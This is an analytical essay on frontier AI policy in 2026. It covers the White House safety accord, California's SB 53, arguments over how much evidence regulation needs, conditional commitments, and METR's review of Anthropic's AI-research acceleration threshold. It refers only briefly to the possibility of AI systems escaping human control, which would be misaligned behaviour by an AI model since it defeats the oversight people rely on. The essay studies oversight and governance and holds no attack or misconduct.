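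The White House accord required the companies' agreement but no consensus among experts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. The first deadline is 31 December, by which each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce its roadmap, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January, each company should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The administration was also considering binding rules, according to Open Magazine's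 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Two international plans are still proposals. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

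Governments have passed disclosure laws and required some testing on the basis of a credible possibility of serious harm. They have not banned the release of models, perhaps as much because of the cost as because of the limited evidence. The leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law required little more of them, whereas a ban on releasing a model could cost a company billions.

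### How much proof should a law require?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, a year before he signed SB 53. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" and asked three academics to lead a study. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), acknowledged that experts "disagree on the probability" of severe harm but did not recommend waiting for them to agree.

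Bommasani and colleagues wanted lawmakers to accept simulations, theory and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. But physicists agree on how the weapon works, whereas AI experts disagree about whether a system would try to escape control, so the example helps their case less than it seems to. Their practical recommendations, which do not depend on the example, were that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and that somebody collect reports of harm. All of these would produce evidence for later laws. Bommasani and 19 co-authors made a similar case in *Science* that summer.

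In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned that demanding proof before regulating can delay rules that would help supply it. They distinguished substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A government that knows little about an ingredient may have good reason to postpone a ban, but it also has a reason to require a label.

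Casper and colleagues listed 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and letting courts compare a developer's safety records with its rivals'. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine fully and five partly. The United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

In 2024, Bommasani and 16 others published an article saying that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues also criticised this article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The criticism is fair, but the two groups disagree less than it suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing bans, and the California report recommended several of the measures on their list.

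Their argument is stronger against Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risks, meaning those it adds to the risks of earlier technology. But much of the evidence belongs to the companies, and lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. Unless a law requires companies to keep records, waiting may give researchers very little to study.

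Waiting can also make an experiment harder to run. An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how METR randomly assigned programmers to work with or without AI tools. The tools of early 2025 seemed to slow them down slightly. When METR studied later tools, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they feared having to work without AI. Even so, the essay defends the norm that policy should rest on established science, arguing that relaxing it would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI laws. It expresses hope that researchers can agree on enough to support technical standards in time.

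### Can early rules do lasting harm?

Bommasani and colleagues cited the history of the internet to argue for acting early. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and by the time security became urgent the weaknesses were hard to remove. The same reasoning applies to laws, since a badly designed early rule can be just as hard to remove. Their report's history of tobacco includes an example. Cigarette companies lobbied for a weak warning instead of a stronger one, and in 1966 American packs began to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The weak federal rule then blocked stricter state rules.

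Thresholds based on computing power could also become outdated, because developers keep getting the same performance from less computation. SB 53 partly allows for this by having a state agency recommend updates to its definitions every year.

Another objection is that rules favour large firms, which can more easily afford lawyers. Privacy law provides some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors in the week after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, and that the vendor market became 17 per cent more concentrated. SB 53 avoids much of the problem by sparing smaller companies its heaviest duties. But a start-up could train an equally dangerous model, so the exemption gives up some safety to protect competition.

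### Agreeing on a response instead of a probability

A conditional commitment lets people who disagree about a danger agree on what they will do if it begins to look real. They have to settle four things in advance:

1. the warning sign, such as AI doubling the speed of AI research;
2. the measurement, including who makes it, how often, and how certain the result must be;
3. the response, such as a pause in training until outside reviewers approve new safeguards, and how soon it must start;
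4. the conditions under which anyone may change or end the promise.

Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion. The company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the warning sign will appear within two years, while the regulator thinks the chance is 60 per cent. An immediate pause would cost the company the full $1 billion, but by its own estimate, a pause that takes effect only if the sign appears has an expected cost of $50 million. The regulator still gets a pause in the cases that worry it most. For a similar reason, the Montreal Protocol's review clause made it easier for governments to sign.

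The company and the regulator must still agree that the warning sign would justify the response, which may be difficult. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even one of the strongest potential warning signs would hardly have brought the two sides closer. Someone who thinks a sign proves almost nothing has little reason to promise an expensive response to it.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have internal triggers for stronger safeguards, but also cites experiments in which groups could avoid a climate catastrophe by contributing enough money. When the players were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. A trigger that everyone can recognise is therefore important for cooperation as well as legal clarity.

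### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which can be met by either observed or expected acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold because of the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models.

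METR had been questioning Anthropic's measurements for months. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, although it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

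METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its findings five days before Anthropic's filing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

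With these figures, whether a trigger is met depends on its wording. If research runs at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The doubling would meet a threshold of 2 for overall speed, but AI's contribution would fall short of the same threshold. The estimate's range is also too wide to tell whether the true value is above or below 2, so a useful commitment would say whether to act on the central estimate or the top of the range.

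People who had studied the case reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding that the company had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic based its own announcement only on what it expected. A trigger that includes expectations is good for precaution because it can take effect before the danger arrives, but outsiders then have to check a forecast instead of a measurement.

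Outsiders could not check much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger that the threshold was meant to detect. Anthropic also gave METR unusually wide access and let it share its main conclusions freely. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations. Casper and colleagues' list suggests a better arrangement, in which the public sees a redacted version and a government authority sees everything.

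The response was the weakest part of the commitment. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so meeting the threshold did not oblige it to stop training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but leaving any slowdown to an industry-wide agreement. Mengesha describes a related provision in Anthropic's proposals that lets the company lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If every developer reserved that right, a single developer that passed a threshold without the safeguards could free all the others to lower theirs.

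The law does not prevent such withdrawals, though SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers and government agencies would file dated plans stating their triggers, their responses and the money set aside to carry them out. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The bond would have to be large compared with what the company could earn by carrying on.
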